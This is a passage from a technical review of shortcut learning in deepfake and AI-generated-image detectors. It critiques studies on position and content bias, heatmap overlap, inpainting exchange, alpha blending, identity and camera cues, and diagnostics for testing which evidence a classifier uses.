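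### Attention to the centre, hair and background

Researchers usually attribute detectors' poor results on new deepfakes to differences between forgery methods. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Unbiased Deepfake Detection via Token-Level Shuffling and Mixing*, argue that detectors also fail when the forgery method stays the same and something irrelevant changes. If they are right, some failures come from shortcuts, not just from unfamiliar forgery traces.

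They describe two such shortcuts. *Position bias* means relying on a fixed part of the picture, usually the centre. Preprocessing crops pictures around the face, so forged regions tend to be in similar places. *Content bias* means relying on things unrelated to forgery, such as hair, clothes or background. For example, if a training set contains many forgeries of the same few people, their appearance becomes predictive of forgery.

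Their evidence starts with attention maps from a vision transformer that they initialized with CLIP weights and trained on FaceForensics++, a widely used set of manipulated face videos. In some pictures, the transformer's attention stayed near the centre whether or not that area was forged, and it missed a tampered mouth lower down. In others, its attention was strongest on clothes or the background.

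These maps are raw attention from the last layer, so a bright collar may have raised the score for "real", the score for "fake" or neither. Fu and colleagues also selected maps with clear activation from three of the layer's attention heads, and the other heads may have attended to different things. Some of the bright background patches could be outlier tokens. Grad-CAM++ maps, computed at the transformer's first block, showed similar patterns in selected pictures.

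#### Covering the centre

To measure position bias, Fu and colleagues covered a square in the centre of each test picture. The test pictures came from FaceForensics++, like the training pictures, so any drop in performance could not be due to an unfamiliar forgery method. They repeated the test on a detector whose training shuffles and mixes patches to discourage both biases. The scores are areas under the ROC curve:

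| Side of square, in pixels | Ordinary detector | Detector with shuffling and mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| 16 | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| 32 | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| 48 | 93.4% | 97.4% |
| 64 | 95.8% | 97.4% |

The ordinary detector lost more, which supports the claim of position bias. But it never lost more than 4.7 points, so it could usually do without the centre. Some loss is also reasonable, because the centre of a cropped face is around the nose. A face swap changes that area, so the square hides real evidence of forgery.

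Oddly, the ordinary detector did worse when the covering square was 16 pixels wide than when it was 32, and worse at 48 than at 64. The transformer's 16-pixel patches may explain this. If the squares are exactly centred, those of 32 and 64 pixels cover whole patches, while those of 16 and 48 pixels cut through patches and leave artificial edges inside them. Part of the drop may therefore come from these edges, which could resemble the blending edges of a forgery.

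Covering a square of the same size away from the centre would show how much of the loss is specific to the centre. A more direct test would be to crop the same forged frames so that the face is near a corner. The tampering would be unchanged, but a detector that depends on position should perform worse.

#### Testing for content

To test for content bias, Fu and colleagues froze each detector and trained simple classifiers on its features to recognise three attributes: a particular person, being male and being Black. They then used these classifiers' scores to separate real pictures from fake ones. A classifier for men should do no better than chance at this, with an area under the curve of about 0.5, unless the features that indicate sex also help to separate real from fake. The ordinary detector's results were further from 0.5 than those of the detector with shuffling and mixing.

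The result suggests that the ordinary detector's features mix content with forgery, but it could have other causes. If more of the fake pictures show men, even a perfect classifier for men would do better than chance at identifying fakes. If a detector's features contain little information about sex, the classifier built on them will be close to chance for that reason alone. As with the information that leaks between bird parts, finding an attribute in the features does not show that the detector's output depends on it. Putting the same forged face on different backgrounds and comparing the scores would test that dependence.

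Fu and colleagues' results also show that pretraining on objects and scenes can help as well as harm a detector. On Celeb-DF, a dataset not used in training, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet scored 81.7% and one pretrained with CLIP scored 88.4%. On the other three datasets not used in training, the difference ranged from almost nothing to about five points in favour of CLIP.

### Comparing maps with visible flaws

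The cases so far rely mostly on selected pictures. In January 2026, Xiao and colleagues published X-AIGD, a dataset for measuring whether a detector's map falls on the flaws a person can see. It covers entirely AI-generated pictures, not altered photographs.

The dataset has 4,000 real photographs, each with a newly written or collected caption, and 52,000 fakes, made by having 13 image generators produce a picture from every caption. The fakes have roughly the same subjects as the real photographs, so the presence of a dog or a bus is little help in telling whether a picture is genuine.

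Twelve annotators then outlined the visible flaws in a subset of the fakes. The paper reports 3,035 annotated pictures in its description of the dataset but 3,337 in an appendix table. The flaws belong to seven categories, including unnatural textures, warped edges, garbled symbols, malformed objects and violations of physics such as wrong reflections. Three annotators worked on each picture in turn, each adding what the previous ones had missed. The annotators marked 18,202 flaws in total, 56% of them distorted edges and shapes.

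Xiao and colleagues computed heatmaps for the "fake" label from seven existing detectors, kept everything above a cutoff of 0.5, and compared the result with the outlines:

| Detector | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Intersection over union | Pixel precision | Pixel recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 82.5% | 74.8% | 9.0% | 14.8% | 18.8% |
| CoDE | 76.5% | 57.2% | 2.9% | 11.5% | 3.8% |
| Gram-Net | 62.7% | 95.0% | 5.8% | 16.9% | 8.1% |
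| DRCT-CLIP | 53.0% | 71.4% | 0.7% | 13.7% | 0.8% |
| FatFormer | 52.1% | 16.3% | 0.5% | 10.2% | 0.5% |
| UnivFD | 50.2% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| CNNSpot | 48.6% | 5.6% | 0.9% | 7.7% | 1.0% |

Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on real and fake pictures. Pixel precision is the share of the highlighted area that falls on flaws, and pixel recall is the share of the flawed area that the map highlights. Xiao and colleagues concluded from these results that existing detectors barely use visible flaws.

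#### Which detectors are informative

Four of the seven detectors performed close to chance on these pictures. UnivFD labeled only 1% of the fakes as fake, so its maps mostly explain a label it did not assign. Gram-Net caught nearly all the fakes, but it also flagged about 70% of the real photographs. Maps from a detector that can't tell real pictures from fakes don't show what evidence a working detector uses.

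The paper's main example maps show FatFormer highlighting smooth backgrounds and DRCT-CLIP highlighting scattered edges, but these two detectors were only 52.1% and 53.0% accurate. DRCT-ConvB and CoDE are the informative cases because both were right much more often than chance.

#### What the overlap should be compared with

A random region's expected pixel precision equals the share of the picture that flaws cover. Xiao and colleagues calculated this share for individual pictures but did not report the average, so the precision figures are hard to interpret. If flaws cover 5% of the picture, DRCT-ConvB's precision is about three times that of a random region, and CoDE's is 2.3 times. If flaws cover 15%, neither does better than a random region. The first case would be evidence that the detectors make some use of visible flaws, or of something near them.

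The cutoff also has a large effect on the overlap scores. Precision and recall have the same numerator, the area where the map and the flaws overlap, so dividing one by the other gives the size of the highlighted region:

$$\frac{\text{highlighted area}}{\text{flawed area}} = \frac{\text{pixel recall}}{\text{pixel precision}}$$

The ratio of highlighted area to flawed area is 1.27 (18.8/14.8) for DRCT-ConvB, 0.33 for CoDE, and 0.04 for UnivFD. Even if every pixel UnivFD highlighted had been on a flaw, its intersection over union could not have exceeded about 4%. Much of the range in intersection over union, from 0.4% to 9.0%, reflects how many pixels in each map were above 0.5 rather than how accurately the maps located the flaws.

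A score of 100% is also unrealistic. People disagree about where a flaw begins and ends, and a network that Xiao and colleagues trained specifically to outline flaws reached an intersection over union of only 27.2%.

The researchers' method of making maps for the two informative detectors may also have lowered the scores. Both detectors work on small windows, so the researchers computed a heatmap for each 224-pixel window and joined the heatmaps. If the software normalised each heatmap separately, even windows that had no influence on the detector's output would contain a bright spot.

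#### Evidence that does not depend on the cutoff

A simpler check, which needs no maps, is whether detectors catch fakes with visible flaws more often than clean ones, as they should if they use those flaws. Xiao and colleagues found no consistent difference, and no significant correlation between accuracy and three measures of image quality. This supports their conclusion, although the near-chance detectors add little here as well. The comparison also mixes pictures from different generators. A detector may do well on an old generator because it saw similar pictures in training, and badly on a newer one for reasons unrelated to visible flaws.

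The most informative result comes from a network that the researchers trained both to judge whether a picture is fake and to outline its flaws. Its verdicts were 89.1% accurate. Its outlines had a pixel precision of 36.2%, but the Grad-CAM map for its verdict had only 11.0%. Both precision figures are measured against the same annotations, so the missing average matters less. The network could locate many of the flaws, but the map suggests that it based its verdict mostly on something else. Part of the gap must come from the methods, since Grad-CAM produces a coarse map and the outlining part of the network had learned to match the annotations directly.

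#### What the low overlap leaves open

Even if the detectors don't rely on visible flaws, they may rely on other legitimate evidence of forgery rather than on objects. A generator produces every pixel of these pictures, so traces such as upsampling patterns can be anywhere. The attention map of a detector that uses these traces would overlap poorly with the flaws that people outlined.

Other invisible cues, such as file format, are shortcuts. Xiao and colleagues point out that fake pictures are usually PNG files and real ones JPEG files, and they compressed the fakes when training their own models. If the test files still differed in format, an existing detector could have scored well just by recognising JPEG compression. The paper calls everything except visible flaws "uninterpretable features", which covers both a generator's traces and a difference in file format.

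### When eyes and mouths are bright

With faces, it is particularly hard to tell whether a detector is responding to an object part or to evidence of forgery. Pretrained networks are likely to respond to eyes and mouths, which many forgery methods also change. An attention map that is bright on the eyes could therefore reflect either.

Researchers interpret such maps differently depending on the task. Du and colleagues count attention to the eyes, nose, mouth and beard as correct for manipulated faces, but count attention to the eyes as a mistake when the forger changed the hair. These judgments are consistent because the forged region differs. Their treatment of eyebrows is less clear. They describe attention to the brows in one manipulated face as an error that their method corrected, but they write elsewhere that Face2Face, the manipulation method in their training data, mainly changes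 the lips and eyebrows.

The same problem affects the centre of the picture. Fu and colleagues treat a bright centre in a map as a warning sign. In the pictures with filled-in regions that Du and colleagues used, the forgery is always a 128-by-128-pixel square in the middle. A detector that had only learned to look at the centre would produce a map that looks perfect on all of these pictures.

Researchers also disagree about how concentrated a good map should be. Du and colleagues present narrow maps on the altered parts as a success. Xiao and colleagues, who trained a detector to attend to the annotated flaws, praise its maps for being broader and covering "potential artifact regions" such as the limbs of people and animals. Generators often make mistakes in limbs, but limbs are also parts of objects, so a detector that highlights every limb, flawed or not, would match this description equally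 well.

Some training methods build in a link between parts of the face and forgery. *AIFIND* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns from written descriptions of flaws in particular parts of the face. To choose the descriptions for a training picture, a program measures properties such as blur, colour and texture in the eyes, nose, cheeks and mouth, and checks for visible boundaries along the jawline and the edge of the face. If the picture is fake, the program assigns the descriptions that match the highest-scoring measurements.

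This procedure does not use the location of the tampering. The colour score, for example, is the difference in brightness between a face part and the surrounding skin. Eyes and lips differ from skin in genuine faces too, so unless the program adjusts for what is normal for each part, it could describe the eyes as flawed when the forger changed only the cheeks. Training on such descriptions encourages a detector to respond to the eyes in any fake face, so a bright area there in its attention map may reflect only the descriptions.

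#### Making the interpretation testable

The claim that a detector has found the tampering needs a test that could show it to be false. Pairs of pictures can provide one by separating the effect of the face part from that of the forgery. The attention maps should be specific to the "fake" label, and the comparison should use their values before normalisation.

| Test picture | Expected map if the detector follows tampering | Expected map if it follows face parts |
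|---|---|---|
| Only the mouth altered | Mouth brighter than in the original | Almost the same as for the original |
| Only the background altered | Altered area brighter than in the original | Almost the same as for the original |
| Genuine picture of the same face | Low values on the eyes and mouth | Eyes and mouth about as bright as in a forged picture |

A detector might also follow both, in which case the size of the change matters more than its direction.

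Researchers could make some of these comparisons with existing data. Du and colleagues had masks that show exactly which pixels Face2Face changed, so they could have reported the share of each map inside the altered region for the whole test set, but they presented only example pictures as evidence on the maps. A uniform map would again be too easy a baseline for that share. A better baseline is the map of a network trained only to recognise people, computed on the same forged pictures. If the forgery detector's maps overlap the altered pixels no better than that network's maps do, the overlap is not evidence that the detector has found the forgery.

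## Shortcuts that have no location in the image

Comparing a map with a mask works only if the shortcut and the evidence are in different places. Many cues have no separate location. JPEG compression, resizing, a camera's internal processing and image generators all affect pixels across the whole image. The subject of a picture can also be a shortcut, for example if most of the forgeries in a training set show the same few people. Their faces occupy only part of the picture, but it is the same part that a forger would have changed. In all these cases the heatmap still has bright regions, which can easily be mistaken for an explanation.

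### What a map shows when the cue is everywhere

Suppose a detector adds up a faint processing trace over the 196 patches of a picture, and each patch adds 0.005 to a "fake" score of 0.98. Covering any patch lowers the score by the same small amount, so an occlusion map should be flat. In practice, the trace will be slightly stronger in some places. If the drop is 0.004 on plain sky and 0.006 along the edge of a roof, normalising the map turns the sky black and gives the roof edge the maximum brightness. A viewer would conclude that the detector found something wrong with the roof, although no single patch matters much.

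Grad-CAM tends to highlight objects for a different reason. It adds up feature maps, and those of a pretrained network are often strongest on objects and sharp outlines. If one feature responds to both fur and a processing trace, the map will be bright on the fur. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows Grad-CAM maps for a detector of generated pictures that averages its features over the whole picture before classifying it. The maps are brightest on object boundaries and high-contrast textures, and they look similar for real and generated pictures. These are selected examples, but a map that looks the same for both labels can't explain how the detector distinguishes real pictures from generated ones.

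### Restoring the original background

Inpainting replaces one region of a photograph with generated content. Most current tools compress the whole photograph into a small grid of numbers with an autoencoder, generate new content for the chosen region, and then decode the whole grid back into pixels. The decoder therefore redraws the entire picture, including the unedited parts, and loses some of the finest detail, such as sensor noise.

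*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* measures how much detectors rely on this change with a test called inpainting exchange. The researchers copy the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region and leave the generated content as it is. A detector that had found the generated content should still label the picture as fake. The test set has 30,000 photographs, each with an inpainted version and an exchanged version. The researchers saved all three versions with identical JPEG settings, so file format cannot explain any difference. They tested 16 detectors, including these:

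| Detector | Accuracy on standard inpainting | Accuracy after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% |
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| C2P-CLIP | 69.6% | 56.2% |
| UnivFD | 55.2% | 55.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so UnivFD lost little only because it had little to lose.

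One objection is that the exchange creates an unnatural hybrid, with a seam where the old and new pixels meet, and that this confuses the detectors. To check, the researchers varied the ingredients separately and recorded how often Corvi2023 labelled the result as fake:

| Picture | Generated content? | Background redrawn by the autoencoder? | Labelled fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | No | No | 1% |
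| Real photograph passed through the autoencoder | No | Yes | 91% |
| Inpainted picture with the original pixels restored inside the edited region | No | Yes | 88% |
| Standard inpainting | Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Inpainting exchange | Yes | No | 11% |

Corvi2023's output depends almost entirely on the background and barely on whether the picture contains any generated content. Softening the seam made little difference to the results.

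B-Free is a partial exception. When the edit covered at most 5% of the picture, the share of forgeries it caught fell from 95% to 51%, so it still found many small edits without the background trace. The researchers describe 51% as chance, but B-Free wrongly flags only about 2% of real photographs, and flagging pictures at random at that rate would catch only about 2% of forgeries. When the edit covered more than 40% of the picture, B-Free caught 99%.

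Heatmaps would have given little warning of the problem. The researchers also trained four networks themselves and compared their maps with the edited regions. One of them, an EfficientNet trained on standard inpainting, was 95.2% accurate on such pictures and 56.7% accurate after the exchange. The mean intersection over union between its Grad-CAM maps and the edited regions barely changed, from 0.466 to 0.476. If the mean covers both the edited region and the rest of the picture, as is common, even a map that highlighted nothing would score about 0.43, because the edits cover 14% of a picture on average. The paper also includes example maps in which the highlighted area spreads over the whole picture for standard inpainting and shrinks to the edit after the exchange, but the averages suggest that this contrast is not typical.

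The autoencoder's trace is real evidence that a picture has been through a generator, but poor evidence that someone has changed the content. A detector that relies on the trace flags unedited photographs and misses edits made with tools that keep the original background, as some popular tools already do. Corvi2023 was 58.1% accurate on the output of Photoshop's Generative Fill.

The researchers recommend training on a mixture of standard and exchanged pictures, but removing the shortcut from the training data this way did not make the remaining evidence easy to learn. With equal shares of each, the EfficientNet's accuracy on exchanged pictures rose from 56.7% to 68.1%, while its accuracy on standard ones fell from 95.2% to 88.8%. On exchanged pictures from an inpainting tool absent from the training data, its accuracy was only 57.8%.

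### Do face-swap detectors look for pasting?

A face swap usually ends with alpha blending, which pastes the new face into the original frame:

$$I = M \odot I_F + (1 - M) \odot I_B$$

Here $I_F$ is the new face and $I_B$ is the original frame. The mask $M$ is 1 inside the face, 0 outside it, and often between 0 and 1 along the border. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (Yermakov, Cech and colleagues, 2026) proposes that recent face-swap detectors succeed mainly by finding traces of this blending, and depend much less on implausible features or a generator's fingerprint. Unlike compression, blending leaves traces that have a location. But they surround the face, so a coarse map would be bright on and around the face whether the detector used blending traces, implausible features or a fingerprint.

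Yermakov and colleagues tested the idea with self-blended images. A program makes these by slightly altering a copy of a real photograph and blending the face from one version into the other, so the result contains blending but nothing from a generator. They measured how well detectors trained on FaceForensics++ separated these images from untouched ones in nine datasets. The area under the ROC curve averaged 97.6% for the detector GenD and 97.4% for ForAda, although neither was trained on self-blended images. It averaged 90.6% for FS-VFM, which they treat as an exception, though this is still far above the 50% expected by chance.

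An even simpler edit also worked. The researchers brightened a real face by 10% and pasted it back with a sharp edge, and GenD separated the edited frames from real ones with a score above 96%. With a blurred edge, the face had to be about 60% brighter to produce the same score. To check that GenD was not just reacting to brightness, they brightened whole frames in the comparison set by the same amount. FS-VFM was less sensitive to this edit.

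These tests show that blending is enough to trigger the detectors, but not whether the detectors need it to recognise actual deepfakes. A retraining experiment addresses that question more directly. A network trained on FaceForensics++ scored 89.3% on average across 15 test sets. Adding 720 self-blended images labelled "fake" to the training data raised this to 91.1%, and adding them with the label "real" lowered it to 82.8%. The "real" label trains the network to ignore blending, so the drop of 6.5 points suggests that the original network relied partly on it. But 82.8% is still well above chance, so the retrained network must have used other evidence or not fully unlearned blending.

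#### Shortcut or legitimate evidence?

Blending edges are the right evidence for determining whether someone has pasted a face into a picture, but they are a shortcut for determining whether AI generated the face, because brightening a face in an ordinary photo editor leaves them too. The formal definition by Steinmann and colleagues leads to the same conclusion, since it makes relevance depend on the intended task.

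Geirhos and colleagues instead define a shortcut by whether the rule fails on systematically different data. Blending traces carry over well between datasets of face swaps, but a wholly generated face has none. GenD scored 23.9% on one set of such faces, and a score below 50% means that it usually rated the generated faces as more genuine than the real ones. By this definition, relying on blending alone is a shortcut, even if it works on most public benchmarks.

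Yermakov and colleagues call blending a shortcut and then build a detector, BlenD, around it. They trained BlenD on 25,000 varied real photographs and self-blended versions of them, without any deepfakes. It averaged 91.3% on 15 datasets, compared with 90.4% for GenD and 90.0% for FS-VFM. However, they used 4,474 fake videos to choose the best version of the network. These videos came from four of the datasets they later tested it on, but were different from the test videos.

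On the wholly generated faces, BlenD scored 71.5%, better than GenD but still weak. As another remedy, the researchers averaged the outputs of BlenD and FS-VFM, which raised the average over the 15 datasets to 94.0%. The gain suggests that the two detectors make different mistakes, as they would if FS-VFM relies less on blending.

### Swapping the subjects

Swapping the subjects of real and generated pictures should reveal whether a detector relies on what the pictures show. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on real pictures of cats and generated pictures of dogs, then tested it on the reverse. A detector should do about as well as before if it relies on traces of generation, but get nearly every picture wrong if it relies entirely on the animal, because it would call every dog fake and every cat real. These opposite predictions make the test more decisive than most.

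Performance dropped sharply for the detector that averages features over the whole picture, which indicates that this detector had learned to recognise the animals. A heatmap could hardly have shown this, because a detector that recognises cats and one that finds flaws in generated fur would both highlight the cat.

The training set was an extreme case, however, because the animal predicted the label perfectly. The experiment shows that such a detector can learn the subject in that case, but not how much detectors trained on more varied pictures rely on it. To find out, a developer could search an existing training set for subjects whose pictures are mostly real or mostly fake, then test the detector on pictures of those subjects with the rarer label.

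As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose a detector called MDMF, which keeps the patches separate. A frozen DINOv2 network describes each patch, and a small trained network converts the descriptions into shorter ones that should retain traces of generation and discard the subject. The detector then compares the test picture $y$ with $R$ real reference pictures $x_1, \dots, x_R$:

$$S(y) = \frac{1}{R^2}\sum_{r,r'} k(x_r, x_{r'}) + k(y,y) - \frac{2}{R}\sum_r k(x_r, y)$$

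The function $k$ measures similarity and equals 1 for identical pictures. The first term is the same for every test picture and the second is always 1, so only the last term varies. The score is high when the picture's patches are unlike those of the real pictures.

On pictures from nine generators, the detector reached an area under the curve of 90.1% when it averaged the features and 93.2% when it kept the patches separate. Adding the comparison with real pictures raised the patch-based score to 95.7% but lowered the averaged-feature score to 86.5%, so the comparison helps only when the detector keeps the patches separate. These figures measure performance on different generators. The label swap is more direct evidence about subject matter, and the patch-based detector remained stable in that test.

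### Measuring how much identity remains

For face forgeries, the relevant subject is the person. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* measures how strongly a network's features group pictures by identity. For each pair of pictures, the researchers compute the cosine similarity of the features, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. They then subtract the average for pairs that show different people from the average for pairs that show the same person:

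$$\Delta S = S_{\text{same person}} - S_{\text{different people}}$$

They computed this gap for the final layer of CLIP before and after training it on FaceForensics++ to detect forgeries:

| Dataset | Before forgery training | After forgery training |
|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ (used in training) | 0.333 | 0.317 |
| Celeb-DF | 0.385 | 0.398 |
| DFDC | 0.392 | 0.413 |

An ideal forgery detector would need little information about identity, yet forgery training left the grouping by identity almost unchanged. The paper also argues that reliance on identity grows on unfamiliar datasets. The evidence for this is thin, because the increases are only 0.013 and 0.021 and the paper doesn't estimate how much they would vary between training runs. The gap also measures only whether the features contain identity information, not whether the detector's output depends on it.

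To link identity to the detector's mistakes, the researchers found the directions in CLIP's feature space along which the average features of different people vary most. Images that the detector misclassified had, on average, a larger share of their features along these directions. This is a correlation, and something else, such as a forgery with very faint traces, could cause both the larger share and the mistakes.

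The next test intervenes on the features. If the columns of $U$ are the identity directions, the researchers replace a picture's features $f$ with:

$$f^{(\lambda)} = f - \lambda\, U U^\top f$$

At $\lambda = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\lambda = 1$ the identity component disappears. They trained a linear classifier on the altered features from FaceForensics++ and measured its detection performance, in per cent:

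| $\lambda$ | FaceForensics++ | Celeb-DF | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.8 | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| 0.2 | 85.3 | 67.4 | 67.0 |
| 0.4 | 84.2 | 66.9 | 66.5 |
| 0.6 | 85.3 | 66.8 | 65.8 |
| 0.8 | 85.1 | 67.8 | 66.2 |

The best results on the two unfamiliar datasets are only 1.4 and 1.3 points above the starting value, and performance doesn't rise steadily with suppression. These results only weakly support the claim that identity is a major cause of failure.

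The test is also weaker than it looks, because a linear classifier can undo any partial suppression. At $\lambda = 0.8$, the identity component shrinks to a fifth of its size, and the classifier can compensate by making the corresponding weights five times as large. It trained for only two passes through the data, so its weights may not have grown that much. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would have prevented it from recovering the component, but the test went no higher than 0.8.

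The paper's remedy, Geometric Semantic Decoupling, applies a similar subtraction inside the network during training. The method runs the same pictures through a frozen copy of CLIP and finds the 64 strongest directions in CLIP's patch features. It then subtracts the components along those directions from the trained network's last four layers, with a strength that depends on the picture and the layer.

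On single video frames, the resulting detector averaged an area under the curve of 90.4% across five unfamiliar face datasets, against 84.0% for an ordinary CLIP detector. It is unclear whether suppressing the subject produced this gain. In a separate comparison of fixed suppression strengths, accuracy averaged 83.0% at a strength of 0.05 and 83.9% at 0.8, while the adaptive version reached 84.2%. Either very slight suppression is nearly enough, or other differences in training account for much of the improvement.

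### Recognising the camera

Classifiers of ordinary objects can learn invisible cues too. *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task* (Jackson, Bonner and colleagues, 2020) investigates an early example from an industrial task, telling two manufacturers' shampoo bottles apart by tiny differences in the printing of the batch code. Even trained experts find these differences hard to see. An earlier model had failed because the two manufacturers' bottles were photographed with different cameras.

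The researchers recreated the problem under controlled conditions. Four people took 3,090 photographs in the same room with five phones, and each phone covered both manufacturers equally. The researchers then left out some combinations of phone and manufacturer, so that every training picture of manufacturer 1 came from an iPhone or a Samsung and every one of manufacturer 2 came from a Huawei or a Redmi. On a balanced test set, a ResNet34 network was 97.4% accurate after training on all the combinations but 50.5% accurate after training on the restricted set. A network trained only on iPhone and Samsung pictures of both manufacturers was still 95.7% accurate, so having fewer phones in the training data did not cause the drop.

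Sorting the predictions by camera revealed the shortcut. The network trained on the restricted set labelled every iPhone and Samsung picture as manufacturer 1 and nearly every Huawei and Redmi picture as manufacturer 2. On pictures from the fifth phone, a Vivo that was not in its training data, it was 54% accurate, with a fairly even mix of labels. This check requires a record of which camera took each picture and test pictures of each label from each camera, but it doesn't require a heatmap.

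Jackson and colleagues also looked for the signal itself by computing the small changes to a picture that would flip the network's answer. For the network trained on balanced data, the changes clustered around the batch code and other visible features, such as the plastic seam. For the network that had learned to recognize the cameras, they formed pink and green bands in flat, empty areas. A map like this could raise suspicion, because empty plastic is an odd place to find evidence, but it would not have identified the camera as the cause.

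When the researchers converted the pictures to pure black and white, networks could no longer recognise the camera. This largely rules out lens distortion as the cue, because distortion would have shifted the printed dots, and that shift would have survived the conversion. The conversion did not work as a remedy, because the networks could no longer recognise the manufacturer either.

#### Current image encoders

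Few developers would now train on data that separates classes so completely by camera, but weaker correlations are common. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports them in large pretraining datasets. In Re-LAION-2B, a set of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. In ImageNet, JPEG settings differ slightly between classes.

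To test whether a pretrained network detects such cues, the researchers first train a linear classifier to predict the compression, resizing or camera from the network's frozen features. If the classifier succeeds, the features contain this information. They separately test whether the information interferes with recognising objects, using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture by finding the most similar examples. In one run, the test picture has the same compression as the examples of its own class and different compression from all the others. In the other, it has the same compression as the examples of the wrong classes. If compression did not affect the network's features, accuracy would be the same in both runs.

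For a network trained on generated versions of the ImageNet classes, the accuracy gap between the runs was 2.0 points for JPEG compression and 6.1 for resizing. The researchers describe these gaps as comparable to those from training on the original photographs. The effect is modest, but the test shows that cues a viewer would barely notice can change a prediction.

To establish the cause, Stojnić and colleagues then assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class and varied the share of training pictures that had their class's setting. As the share rose, the network became better at predicting compression and more easily distracted by it. Strong correlations between class and setting lowered accuracy on the ordinary test pictures but raised it on test pictures with the same correlation. A test set held out from the training data would have had that correlation too, so the shortcut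 would have raised the measured accuracy. The network also became more sensitive to resizing and to the make of camera, neither of which the researchers had manipulated.

That spillover helps the remedies. One remedy randomly applies blur, colour changes and greyscale conversion to the training pictures, which reduced sensitivity to both processing and cameras. It also raised accuracy on a test set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%, but training on greyscale pictures could help with sketches for reasons unrelated to cameras. The other remedy adds a linear layer to a trained network and trains this layer to make JPEG settings hard to predict while keeping the features close to the originals. This also reduced sensitivity to cameras and other kinds of processing, and the networks recognised objects as well as before or slightly better.

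The same sensitivity is useful for detecting generated pictures. Networks trained with the strong JPEG correlations were better at this than the one trained on the original ImageNet, which averaged 57.3%. JPEG traces are a shortcut for an object classifier, but removing them from a forgery detector may remove evidence.

### Choosing a diagnostic

Most of these tests require someone to suspect a particular shortcut first. For example, someone has to think of the camera before sorting predictions by camera. It partly helps that the effects of compression, resizing and cameras overlap, so a test for one may reveal a general sensitivity to processing. The table lists the result that would point to each kind of shortcut.

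| Possible shortcut | Diagnostic | Result that points to the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Generator processing across the picture | Restore the original pixels outside the edit, or pass a real photograph through the autoencoder | The detector misses the edit, or labels the real photograph as fake |
| Blending traces | Blend a real face into its own photograph | The detector labels the picture as fake |
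| Subject matter | Swap which subjects are real and which are generated | Accuracy falls sharply, possibly below chance |
| A person's identity | Remove the identity directions from the features completely and retrain the final step | Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rises |
| Camera | Test every camera with every label and sort the predictions by camera | Predictions follow the camera |
| Compression or resizing | Process the examples of the right and wrong classes differently, then reverse the settings | Accuracy differs between the two runs |

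## Testing whether the highlighted region drives the prediction

A heatmap that is bright on a hospital tag suggests the classifier relies on the tag. To test this, researchers change the tag or the part of the network that responds to it, and check whether the output changes. Four kinds of intervention are common.

| Intervention | Result that supports reliance on the cue | Result that counts against it |
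|---|---|---|
| Hide the region | The score falls much more than when the same patch covers another region | The score falls about equally in both cases |
| Fill the region with plausible content | The score falls, although the picture still looks normal | The score barely changes |
| Move the cue into pictures of another class | The score for the cue's usual class rises | The score barely changes |
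| Switch off part of the network | The output changes mainly for pictures that contain the cue | The output changes equally often with and without the cue |

The first three tests change the image, and a positive result is harder to explain in other ways with each successive test. Switching off part of the network can also show where the network processes the cue, but a negative result is harder to interpret.

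### Hiding the region

Suppose a classifier gives an X-ray a 90% probability of pneumonia. Covering the hospital tag with a grey square lowers this to 60%, but putting the same square over empty background lowers it to 65%. Most of the 30-point drop then comes from the square itself and only five points are specific to the tag, so the first test alone would overstate how much the classifier relies on the tag.

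The square itself can affect the prediction, because ordinary photographs rarely contain one and the classifier isn't trained to ignore it. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this effect by blacking out 16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs. The predictions of a standard convolutional network shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", probably because of the pattern of black squares. The network's prediction often changed even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant squares first. Once they had covered a quarter of the picture, the new predictions had little to do with the original one.

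This bias also affects heatmaps made by hiding regions, such as LIME's. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps using eight different colours to cover the hidden regions. For the convolutional network, maps made with different colours agreed on the most important regions barely more than random maps would. When they then covered the top-ranked regions, the network's prediction changed about equally often whichever map had ranked them, even a random one. So if the prediction changes when the bright region is hidden, that can seem to confirm any map.

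One remedy is to use a vision transformer and delete patches instead of covering them, as Kang and colleagues did. The transformer that Jain and colleagues tested usually gave the same prediction even with large parts of the picture removed, and its LIME map identified important regions better than a random map did. Another remedy is to train a convolutional network on pictures with half the squares blacked out, so that black squares are no longer unusual. This also worked, but the retrained network may not rely on the same shortcut as the original. Covering other regions of the same size is a simpler check that works for any network.

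Researchers can also hide the object and leave its surroundings visible. *TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) used photographs in which a piece of background from the same picture covers the object. In its examples, an ImageNet classifier still predicted kinds of bird when only branches were visible, and kinds of vehicle when only the street was visible. The surroundings were therefore enough for the classifier to give that type of answer, but it may not need them when the object is visible.

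### Filling the region with plausible content

Inpainting software can replace a tag with texture that matches its surroundings, without leaving a grey square. Generative models can also change features that affect the whole picture. The inpainting exchange, which puts the original background back into an edited photograph, follows the same principle.

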